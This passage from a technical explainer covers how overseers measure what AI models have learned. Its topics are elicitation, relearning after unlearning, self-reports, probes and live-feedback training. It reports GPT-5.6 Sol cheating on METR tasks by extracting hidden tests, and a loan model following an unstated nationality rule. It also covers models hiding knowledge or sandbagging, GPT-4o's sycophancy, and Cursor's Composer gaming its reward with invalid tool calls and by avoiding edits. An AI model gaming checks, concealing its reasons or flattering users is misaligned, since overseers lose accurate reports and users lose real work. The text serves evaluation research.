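Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and an absent one can give identical scores before training, and that both can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much information the model takes in from its examples. Before the model trains on each example, it gives the right answer some probability p, and the example costs −log₂ p bits. An answer the model confidently expects costs almost nothing. The excess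 description length (EDL) is

EDL = total cost of the n examples − n × average cost of a new example after training

Suppose two models are trained to classify columns as cents or dollars. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per example, and both finish at 0.1 bits. If the first model's loss drops after 10 examples, its EDL is 10 × (1 − 0.1), or 9 bits. If the second's drops after 500, its EDL is 450 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first got far less information from its examples, so it probably already had most of what it needed for the task.

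*Bits That Count* (2026) tests this idea on several model families and includes experiments that control what the models know beforehand. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes took only a single example.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, limits the information in another way: training can change only a few randomly chosen weights. Changing 10 to 100 weights closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and changing thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If each weight takes 16 bits, 100 weights can store at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of text. That is too little for most new skills, so much of the improvement must come from what the model already had.

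Some of that improvement may come only from learning the expected format. A model can give the right answer and still score zero because it writes a sentence where the checker accepts only a number, and it can learn the format from very few examples. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

Counting the examples a model needs to improve also can't show whether it already had an ability if a few examples could teach that ability. If 1,000 rules are equally plausible and only one predicts the answer in an example, that example identifies the rule. A model that has never seen the code "Q7", for instance, could learn from one demonstration that it means tenths of a cent. Quick improvement is good evidence of an existing ability only if teaching the ability from scratch would take many more examples.

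Another control is to train on data that can't teach the ability. A few programs can hardly teach algebra, so the improvement in mathematics after programming demonstrations is convincing. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on the small model's weak answers. This raised accuracy slightly on two of the four tasks, though much less than good demonstrations did. The increase suggests that almost any further training can weaken the lock a little. Random labels are a similar control, as are the coin-toss grades in reinforcement learning.

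*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trains a model only on labels it produces itself, which avoids teaching it the task. The researchers also tested the method on a task the model could not have known how to do. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. It did no better than chance. This is a useful negative control, because success would have meant that the method was leaking the answer.

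The third control is a comparison model that lacks the ability but gets the same training. Pythia-1B partly served this purpose, since it was trained on good answers and stayed weak. But it was much smaller and might have been slow to learn anything. A copy of the same model from before the corrections is a better comparison.

In the shop, the overseer could combine these controls by inventing several other codes whose meanings give no clue to "Q7". The overseer then takes one copy that has trained on corrections about "Q7" and one that has not, trains both on demonstrations with the other codes, and tests both on "Q7". If the first copy's score rises from 25% to 85% and the second's from 25% to 30%, the first must have learned the code from the earlier corrections, because the same demonstrations barely helped the second.

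### Relearning as evidence of retained knowledge

The same reasoning applies to a lesson that a system seems to have forgotten. Suppose the shop trains a model on corrections about "Q7" and then on other work, and the model then misreads the code. If it needs 20 examples to get back to 90% accuracy, and a copy that never had the corrections needs 200, part of the lesson probably survived in the weights. A third copy, previously trained on corrections about a different code, would show how much of the difference comes from general practice.

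Researchers use relearning mainly to check unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced a model's score on the targeted material from 78.90 to 0, and further training brought it back to 78.21. Training on the same material could have taught the knowledge again, so the recovery alone doesn't show that the knowledge survived. The researchers therefore also compared retraining on the forgotten material with retraining on material the model was supposed to keep and on unrelated data.

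Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguished the two explanations more clearly. They retrained models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first group. For facts from the models' original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The retraining did not include the tested facts, so the models must have kept them. Deeb and Roger also suggest that unlearning looks more effective on facts taught in an extra round of training. Tests that use such facts may therefore exaggerate how completely a model forgets older knowledge.

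*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that emphasising keywords in the prompt could revive supposedly forgotten knowledge without retraining the model. If the keywords don't contain the answer, the model can't have learned it from the prompt.

Unrelated data can be hard to identify. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with a similar sentence structure restored forgotten answers more effectively than text on the same topic. An overseer who chose control data only by topic might therefore miss similarities in sentence structure. It would be safer to use one control set that shares the topic and another that shares the sentence structure.

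*UNO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, uses an especially strict comparison: a model retrained without the forgotten images. The retrained model and the unlearned models all received the same 50 relearning updates. On a set of celebrity photographs, every unlearned model recovered more of the forgotten material than the retrained model did, so the unlearned models had probably kept some information about it. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained model.

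Slow relearning is harder to interpret than fast relearning. The digit models may have lost the information, or unlearning may have changed the weights in ways that hinder relearning. Without the comparison model, an overseer could not tell whether recovery over 50 updates was fast or slow.

### How scoring changes the result

A claim about capability also depends on which attempts count as successes. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, had this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

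GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model's early submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

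| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, of which three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the overseer leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR's test has few very long tasks, so the way cheating is counted can change the estimate a lot. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

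Counting cheating attempts as failures measures how often the model finishes a task in the permitted way, and counting them as successes measures how often it gets past the checker. Leaving them out gives a fair estimate of honest ability only if the model is equally likely to cheat on tasks it can and can't solve. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the estimate will be too high. The best remedy is to close the loophole and repeat the task, because a cheating attempt shows little about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats.

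### Claiming that an ability is absent

METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. When METR evaluated the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it could rely on a measured range of 75 to 350 minutes. The conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol may well be right, but it depends much more on the trend continuing and on OpenAI's own figures.

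To claim that an ability is absent, an overseer should also show that the test would probably have found it. Password-locked models can help here. Suppose the overseer hides similar abilities in 20 models and the elicitation method recovers 18 of them, or 90%. Suppose too that the method wrongly appears to find the ability in 5% of models that lack it. If it then finds nothing in the agent, the odds that the agent has the ability fall by a factor of

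0.95/0.10 = 9.5

This is far stronger evidence than one wrong answer to a poorly written prompt, but it can't prove that the ability is absent. Observing behaviour can't establish an upper limit on what a system can do, and a natural ability may be harder to bring out than one locked behind a password.

If the evidence is too weak to support either claim, the overseer can say so and take precautions anyway. OpenAI did this before it released a model called Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general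 goal.

OpenAI had not yet found that Astra could do either of these things. It still tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported a positive finding on 1 September 2026. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In separate tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, which it could not have copied from published reports.

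OpenAI ran the test on recent flaws using a level of access to Astra meant for cybersecurity defenders. The default version has stronger safeguards against such requests, so a tester who tried only that version might have mistaken its refusals for inability.

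## Asking the model and reading its internal states

Besides judging the agent by how it does a task, the overseer can ask it what it has learned, read the reasoning it writes before an answer, or measure the numbers the model computes along the way. Any of these might reveal a lesson that the test tasks miss. Researchers have tried these methods on models whose training they controlled to find out how far to trust the results.

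### A learned rule that the model never stated

In *Do models say what they learn*, a preliminary experiment from 2025, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to decide loan applications. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses, and the model wrote out its reasoning before giving its recommendation. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, whatever their finances.

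The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but it never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, and usually only where it summarised the application.

Two applications differed only in the applicant's nationality. Both applicants earned $63,265 a year and spent $64,355. For the Canadian, the model wrote that the deficit was too small to be a major concern and recommended approval. For the American, it treated the same deficit as a serious risk and recommended rejection. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, and only comparing them shows that the recommendation depended on nationality. The overseer in the shop can make the same kind of comparison. If the agent writes that it checked the documentation before converting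 a price, the overseer can change the unit in the documentation and see whether the price changes.

The researchers suggest that the explanations stayed the same because the model never cited nationality before training, so training had no such explanations to reinforce. They didn't ask the trained model what rule it followed, so it might still have been able to state the rule if asked directly.

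### Asking a model about its trained behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about themselves without showing them any examples. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained to write insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with open models. After training on risky gambles, a model described itself as risk-seeking in every answer. After training on insecure code, a model described its code as insecure in 82% to 85% of answers. After training to steer someone into saying a secret word, models showed that they could identify the word in 56% to 72% of answers, depending on the word and the training method.

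These rates need a baseline, because a question such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" has only two answers. The closest one comes from Bozoukov and colleagues, who took the internal change that made a model describe itself as risk-seeking and applied it to questions about code. Only 18% to 22% of the answers then described the model's code as insecure, so the reports depended on the particular behaviour the model had learned.

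Adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's internal states reproduced nearly the whole effect. This fits an explanation a reader proposed in a comment on the loan experiment. A model probably already has an internal representation of insecure code, and training may switch it on, which would affect both the code and what the model writes about it. There may be no equally simple representation of "approve Canadians". But the experiments also used different models, training methods and questions, any of which could explain the different results.

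Some self-reports are more detailed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two OpenAI models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for each option's attributes. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from general knowledge.

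An overseer also needs to know whether a model's self-report changes when its behaviour does. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models of three sizes on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Either kind of training can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. They then trained the models again on right answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the harmfulness of the models' responses from 0 to 1 and asked the models to rate their own harmfulness on the same scale.

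Training the models on wrong trivia answers raised their average measured harmfulness from near zero to 0.71 and their average self-rating from near zero to 0.62. Retraining them on right answers lowered measured harmfulness only to 0.43, but lowered the self-rating to 0.14. The smaller models in particular described themselves as much less harmful than they were. The correlation of 0.79 between the two measures across all 15 models obscures this mismatch. An overseer who asked these models whether retraining had fixed the problem would have been falsely reassured.

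The trivia models' high self-ratings could also be explained by their having learned to answer questions wrongly. An AI system asked whether it is good or evil would be expected to say "good", so a model that gives wrong answers would say "evil". The models trained on insecure code are a better test, and their harmfulness averaged 0.39 and their self-rating 0.36.

### Whether the answer is about this model

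Even an accurate self-report may contain nothing specific to the model that gives it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, examined this using nine sets of behavioural tests and 12 model configurations, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One set measured how often a model abandoned a right answer when a user objected, separately for each school or university subject. The models also predicted these rates. Blandfort and Pawar then correlated the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the situations in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

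| What the models saw | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The last column has an advantage because averaging several answers cancels some of their random errors. It is fairer to compare one model's answers with the behaviour of each model separately. When a model was shown the exact test questions, its answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

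The wording of the question did change how favourable the answers were. For behaviours that would be harmful at a high rate, models that saw only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a right answer under pressure, in any subject, although it sometimes did. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent defers too readily should therefore test it with false corrections rather than ask it.

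These results don't contradict Betley's. His team trained a single strong tendency into each model, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about ordinary differences between situations. A few corrections about prices may change a model too little for it to report the change.

The overseer can use a reset baseline for self-reports by asking the same question of a copy that never received the corrections. If 80% of the corrected agent's answers include the claim that it checks units, and 60% of the other copy's answers do, the claim multiplies the odds that an agent had the corrections by only 0.80/0.60, or about 1.3.

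### Training models to describe themselves

*Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own responses did so better than other models trained on the same data, and that their predictions changed when their behaviour did. Blandfort and Pawar had less success when models had to predict how often they would behave in a certain way across many situations. Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved predictions of the kind in the training data but also changed the behaviour, so the models were then partly describing what they used to do.

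In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) taught hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B one or more known behaviours each. They then separately trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that any copy with the adapter attached would describe what it had been taught. To test the adapter, they attached it to 56 models from another project, each of which had a hidden behaviour and had been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator that could use the adapter named the behaviour within ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool.

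The adapter also produced many false reports, often of behaviours from its own training examples. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that did this, but also in 15.8% of responses from models that didn't. If one model in ten deliberately underperforms, a single such report raises the probability that a given model does so from 10% to only about 19%. In the shop, the overseer would have to attach an adapter to copies that had learned no new lesson and count how often they report one anyway.

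A model may also lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) call this the main weakness of questioning models and try to reduce it by training models to admit factual mistakes when asked.

### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Written reasoning has an advantage over a later report, because the overseer can alter it and see what happens to the answer. In April 2026, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used this to measure how much an answer depends on the reasoning before it. They cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens and made the model answer at once. If pₖ is the probability it then gives to its original answer, and p_T the probability after the full reasoning, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

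CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If pₖ is 0.05 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.95 for the rest, the divergence is about 0.71 bits for the first half and zero for the second, so CIR is about 0.36. If pₖ is already 0.95 before the model starts to reason and stays there, CIR is zero.

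Their second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could follow the reasoning to an answer. They removed the final answer from the text and had GPT-4o mini predict it twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question. SR is the share of cases where the two predictions match.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points.

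To see whether the model needed its reasoning, the team trained it again to answer directly. On puzzles where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, it did about as well without reasoning. Where either measure had ended higher, it did 18 points better with reasoning. An overseer who looks for the lesson in the model's reasoning on the first group of puzzles is therefore reading text that had little to do with the improvement.

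For eight puzzles where both measures had been close to zero, the team first trained the model on 64 good examples of reasoning from a stronger model. After the same reinforcement learning as before, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both measures without reducing accuracy. Because the model was then being tested on what it had been rewarded for, the team checked for one shortcut, which was repeating the question in the reasoning. The gains remained after they removed these repetitions.

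High scores still don't guarantee that the reasoning contains the lesson. In the loan study, researchers took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in each application and kept the original reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas nearly all would have changed if the model had looked only at nationality. When the researchers kept only the first half of the reasoning and let the model write the rest, about 37% stayed the same.

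Readers objected that the reasoning often ended with a clear verdict, which the model may only have repeated as its recommendation. Even so, the recommendation depended on the text, and a reader could have predicted it from the text. The text would probably score well on CIR and SR, even though it leaves out the one fact that decided the case.

### How a probe works

As a language model reads, it passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers for that token, often thousands of them. A probe is a small classifier that looks for information in these lists. To test whether a model's internal states distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a researcher can proceed as follows:

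1. Collect questions, each with right and wrong answers.
2. Give the model a question together with one answer, and record the numbers for the last token at one layer. Repeat this for every answer.
3. Find a set of multipliers, one for each number, that gives right answers high totals and wrong answers low ones.
4. Do the same for other layers, and choose the one that works best on a second set of questions.
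5. Test the chosen probe on a third set without changing it.

Suppose there are only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. One simple probe uses the difference, (2, 0), as its multipliers. A new answer with the numbers (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5, and one with (1.2, 6) scores 2.4, so the probe picks the first. The second number has no effect because its average was the same for right and wrong answers.

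### Knowledge that doesn't reach the output

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to ask whether models know more facts than they express. They take every pair of a right and a plausible wrong answer to a question, and define knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher:

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

An external method may use only the probabilities the model gives to its outputs, while an internal method may also use the model's internal states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than any external method.

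One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs, and a pair was ranked correctly if the right answer scored higher. Scoring each answer by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would write it ranked three pairs correctly, so K, the fraction ranked correctly, was 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer was true and scoring it by the probability of "True" ranked five correctly. A probe of the model's internal states ranked all eight correctly.

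The study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it was missing. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

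For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where no wording of the right answer had appeared.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the team trained the probe on answers labelled right or wrong, while the external methods had no such training. The team also tried only three external methods, although its definition refers to all external methods. When the team had to add the right answer to the list, that was the only answer the model had not written. A useful control would add a wrong answer that the model had not written either and check that the probe doesn't rank it first.

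Hidden knowledge is also hard to use. When the team used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the correct answer to samples that lacked it, which in practice requires someone who already knows the answer.

### Recognising an answer the model doesn't give

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) adapted a method in which police show a suspect the true detail of a crime among invented ones and check whether the suspect reacts more strongly to it. To build his Probe of Internal Recognition, he gives a model multiple-choice questions and records its internal states at the last token of each option. For each question the model answers correctly, he subtracts the average state for the wrong options from the state for the right one. He then averages these differences to get a single direction.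 On a new question, the probe picks the option whose state lies furthest in that direction.

Dingeto instructed eight models to hide what they knew. On questions they could answer when not hiding anything, the probe found the right option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where guessing would give 0.25. On questions they couldn't answer, it scored 0.28 to 0.40. The probe was also tested on a password-locked model built by other researchers, and scored 0.93 on questions the model answered wrongly without its password. In such cases a probe can reveal hidden knowledge that can't be detected from the wrong answer alone.

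Unlearning, by contrast, lowered the probe's score on Gemma 2 9B from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 it scored on questions the model had never been able to answer. When Dingeto removed only knowledge of cybersecurity, the score fell to 0.34 for cybersecurity and from 0.91 to 0.68 for biology. The probe still worked for biology, but the damage extended beyond cybersecurity.

A low score may mean that the model never had the knowledge, that unlearning erased it, or that it survives in a form this probe can't read. Dingeto acknowledges that the probe can't distinguish the first two cases. An overseer who needs to know whether a lesson is gone should therefore also try relearning, as Deeb and Roger did. Dingeto also limits his claims to models not trained to evade the probe.

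### Controls for a probe

A probe with enough training data may learn the task itself instead of finding what the model knows. Researchers can guard against this by testing the probe on new questions, repeating the analysis with shuffled labels to measure how well a probe can do by chance, and training a classifier on the text of the options alone. On one model that Dingeto had trained to hide its answers, the probe found 82% of them and a classifier using only the text found 30%, so most of the information came from the internal states. When models answered in their own words, the figures were 74% and 68%, so the probe found much less that the text did not already reveal. Small training sets also help. A probe trained on ten questions reached 0.82 on Gemma, and it could hardly have learned a whole field of knowledge from so few.

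The probe may also be detecting the model's decision about what to output. On questions with two options, one of Dingeto's probes found the hidden answer 98.5% of the time by detecting which option the model was about to give and selecting the other. He showed this by training the probe on honest answers and testing it on concealed ones, where its accuracy fell to chance. His main probe passed the same test.

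A probe may read information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. To test this, Dingeto added the probe's direction to the internal states at a wrong option. Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction can therefore change the answer, though it usually didn't. A further test did not show that the model needs this direction to answer, so its answers may depend mostly on other information.

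Finally, the overseer may not have the right answers. Dingeto calls his probe "reference-free" because it needs no separate honest model or collection of statements labelled true or false, but it still needs some questions with known answers to find the direction. It can then be applied to questions without known answers, but it shows which option the model favours, and that option may be false. If the overseer taught the agent the wrong unit, the probe would probably pick that unit. Slocum and colleagues' standard probe likewise classed most planted falsehoods as true.

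In the shop, the overseer could combine these controls by inventing 80 codes, each standing for one of four price units. The agent's training includes corrections about 40 of the codes and never mentions the other 40. The overseer finds the probe's direction using unrelated facts that the model knew before training, clears the context and notes, and presents each code with all four units. The probe would get about 10 of each 40 right by guessing. Suppose it gets 30 of the taught codes right, but only 11 of the untaught codes, and only 9 of the taught codes when applied to a copy of the model saved before training. Then the information must have come from the corrections. If the agent still misreads prices marked with the taught codes, it has stored something from the corrections without using it, and the overseer can try a better prompt before training it further.

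## Evidence from systems in everyday use

Codes, probes and saved copies all require an overseer to choose the tasks. Once the agent is at work, its users choose them, and the shop's logs record questions, answers, corrections and complaints. An overseer can use these logs to see whether a lesson makes a difference in practice, but can rarely tell from them what caused an improvement.

### What usage records add and what they lack

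Usage records contain the tasks people bring to the system, so the overseer doesn't have to guess how well a test represents them. They also cover long periods, so they can show failures that appear late, such as a saved note that drops out of the search results after 5,000 conversations. A test of 50 conversations would miss that failure. Usage records can also reveal effects that nobody thought to test for, such as a wrong price in yen.

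On the other hand, nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions in the log. Users, databases and software also change over time. And a shop seldom runs a second agent without the experience, so there is usually no reset baseline.

Changing conditions can look just like learning. Suppose the agent gets 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right. In January, half of the questions are easy, so its overall success rate is

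0.50 × 80% + 0.50 × 40% = 60%

By June, easy questions make up 65% of the total, and the rate is

0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 40% = 66%

The agent has learned nothing. Perhaps the staff learned which questions it gets wrong and stopped asking them.

A change in the mix can also hide real learning. If the agent improves to 82% on easy questions and 44% on hard ones, but hard questions grow to 70% of the total, its overall rate falls to about 55%. The overseer can correct for this by applying the new rates to January's mix, which gives 63%, a gain of 3 points. Somebody has to classify the questions as easy or hard without knowing how the agent did on them, because calling a question hard whenever the agent fails it would make the calculation circular. The correction doesn't account for changes within a category, such as hard questions becoming slightly easier.

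Complaints are an even weaker guide. Suppose the agent makes 100 mistakes a month, and the staff check 40% of its answers and report the mistakes they find. They report about 40. If they come to trust the agent and check only 20%, they report about 20, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, shows how user feedback can mislead both training and testing. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

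OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

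A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal 1 − w, the flattering answer's advantage is

−0.1(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.4w − 0.1

Training therefore favours honesty when w is below 0.25 and flattery when w is above it, so changing w can reverse the model's behaviour even if both signals stay the same.

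OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before and after the release:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, a trial of the new model with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style |
| Tests for sycophancy | None in the release process |
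| First two days after the full release | Behaviour clearly below OpenAI's expectations |

OpenAI gave the favourable user trial more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The user trial failed to detect sycophancy because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and training had already rewarded the model for good ratings. Assigning users to the two versions at random keeps a changing mix of questions from distorting an A/B test, but it doesn't fix this problem. More users would only have given OpenAI a more precise measurement of how much people liked the answers. OpenAI needed a measure that doesn't depend on approval, such as how often the model gives up a right answer when a user offers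 a false correction.

OpenAI released several changes at once, so the evidence doesn't establish which one was responsible for the sycophancy. User ratings are a plausible cause, since OpenAI says they "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". To find out whether they were, it would have to train otherwise identical copies of the model with and without the ratings signal. OpenAI also reports that users' saved memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that they did so in general.

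OpenAI repaired the model in two stages after it finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions in the model's context, which it says removed much of the harm. The weights still contained whatever the model had learned from the update. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Anyone who judged the model by its answers on Monday morning could have concluded that it had unlearned the behaviour, when only its instructions had changed.

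### Products that train on live feedback

ChatGPT's ratings entered training as part of an occasional update. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has shortened the update cycle to hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit as they type. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a large record of which suggestions people accept and reject.

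In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by making a suggestion when p is above 25% and showing nothing otherwise. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other parts of the code.

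Cursor's method for updating the model's weights needs suggestions made by the current version of the model, so after each update the company has to release the new version to users and collect fresh data. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

By Cursor's own measurements, the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept a 28% higher share of them. Multiplying the two changes gives

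0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

so if programmers gave both models the same number of opportunities, they accepted about 1% more suggestions in total. Almost all of the improvement is a reduction in unwanted suggestions. Knowing when to show nothing is a useful lesson, and one that Cursor set out to teach, but it differs from learning to write better code. A perfect filter that removed 21% of the old model's suggestions, all of them ones that users would have rejected, would raise the acceptance rate by 1/0.79 − 1, or about 27%. A real filter would also remove some good suggestions, so the new model may have improved some of its suggestions as well. Jain doesn't report a test on fixed tasks, which could separate the two effects, and doesn't explain how Cursor compared the models.

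By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version on fixed sets of tasks and releases it unless it performs significantly worse than before.

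Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. By its own figures, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The drop in response time complicates the comparison, because people may complain less when they wait less. An edit can also stay in the code because nobody has noticed it is wrong.

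Composer twice learned something Cursor did not intend. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. The model could therefore avoid a penalty by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, and training made such calls more common. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Discarding failures also distorts the records. With 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, and success rates of 80% and 40% as before, the agent completes 60 of the 100. If it makes a broken call on half of the hard tasks and the overseer discards those tasks, the record contains 50 successes in 75 tasks. The measured success rate rises from 60% to 67%, although users get ten fewer tasks done.

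Composer's other unintended lesson was to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid a penalty by not editing. This was harder to recognise as a fault because asking is often right when a request is unclear. Cursor was tracking how often Composer edited code, so it noticed the problem and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, but that such tricks are less likely to succeed with users than in a simulation. Someone with work to finish will notice a useless answer that a simulated test would record as a higher score. The argument fits Composer, because both of its tricks got in the way of users' work, but not GPT-4o, because users in the trial liked its answers. Live feedback can expose a fault only if users notice and dislike it, and if that dislike reaches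 the overseer.

### A disputed scientific discovery

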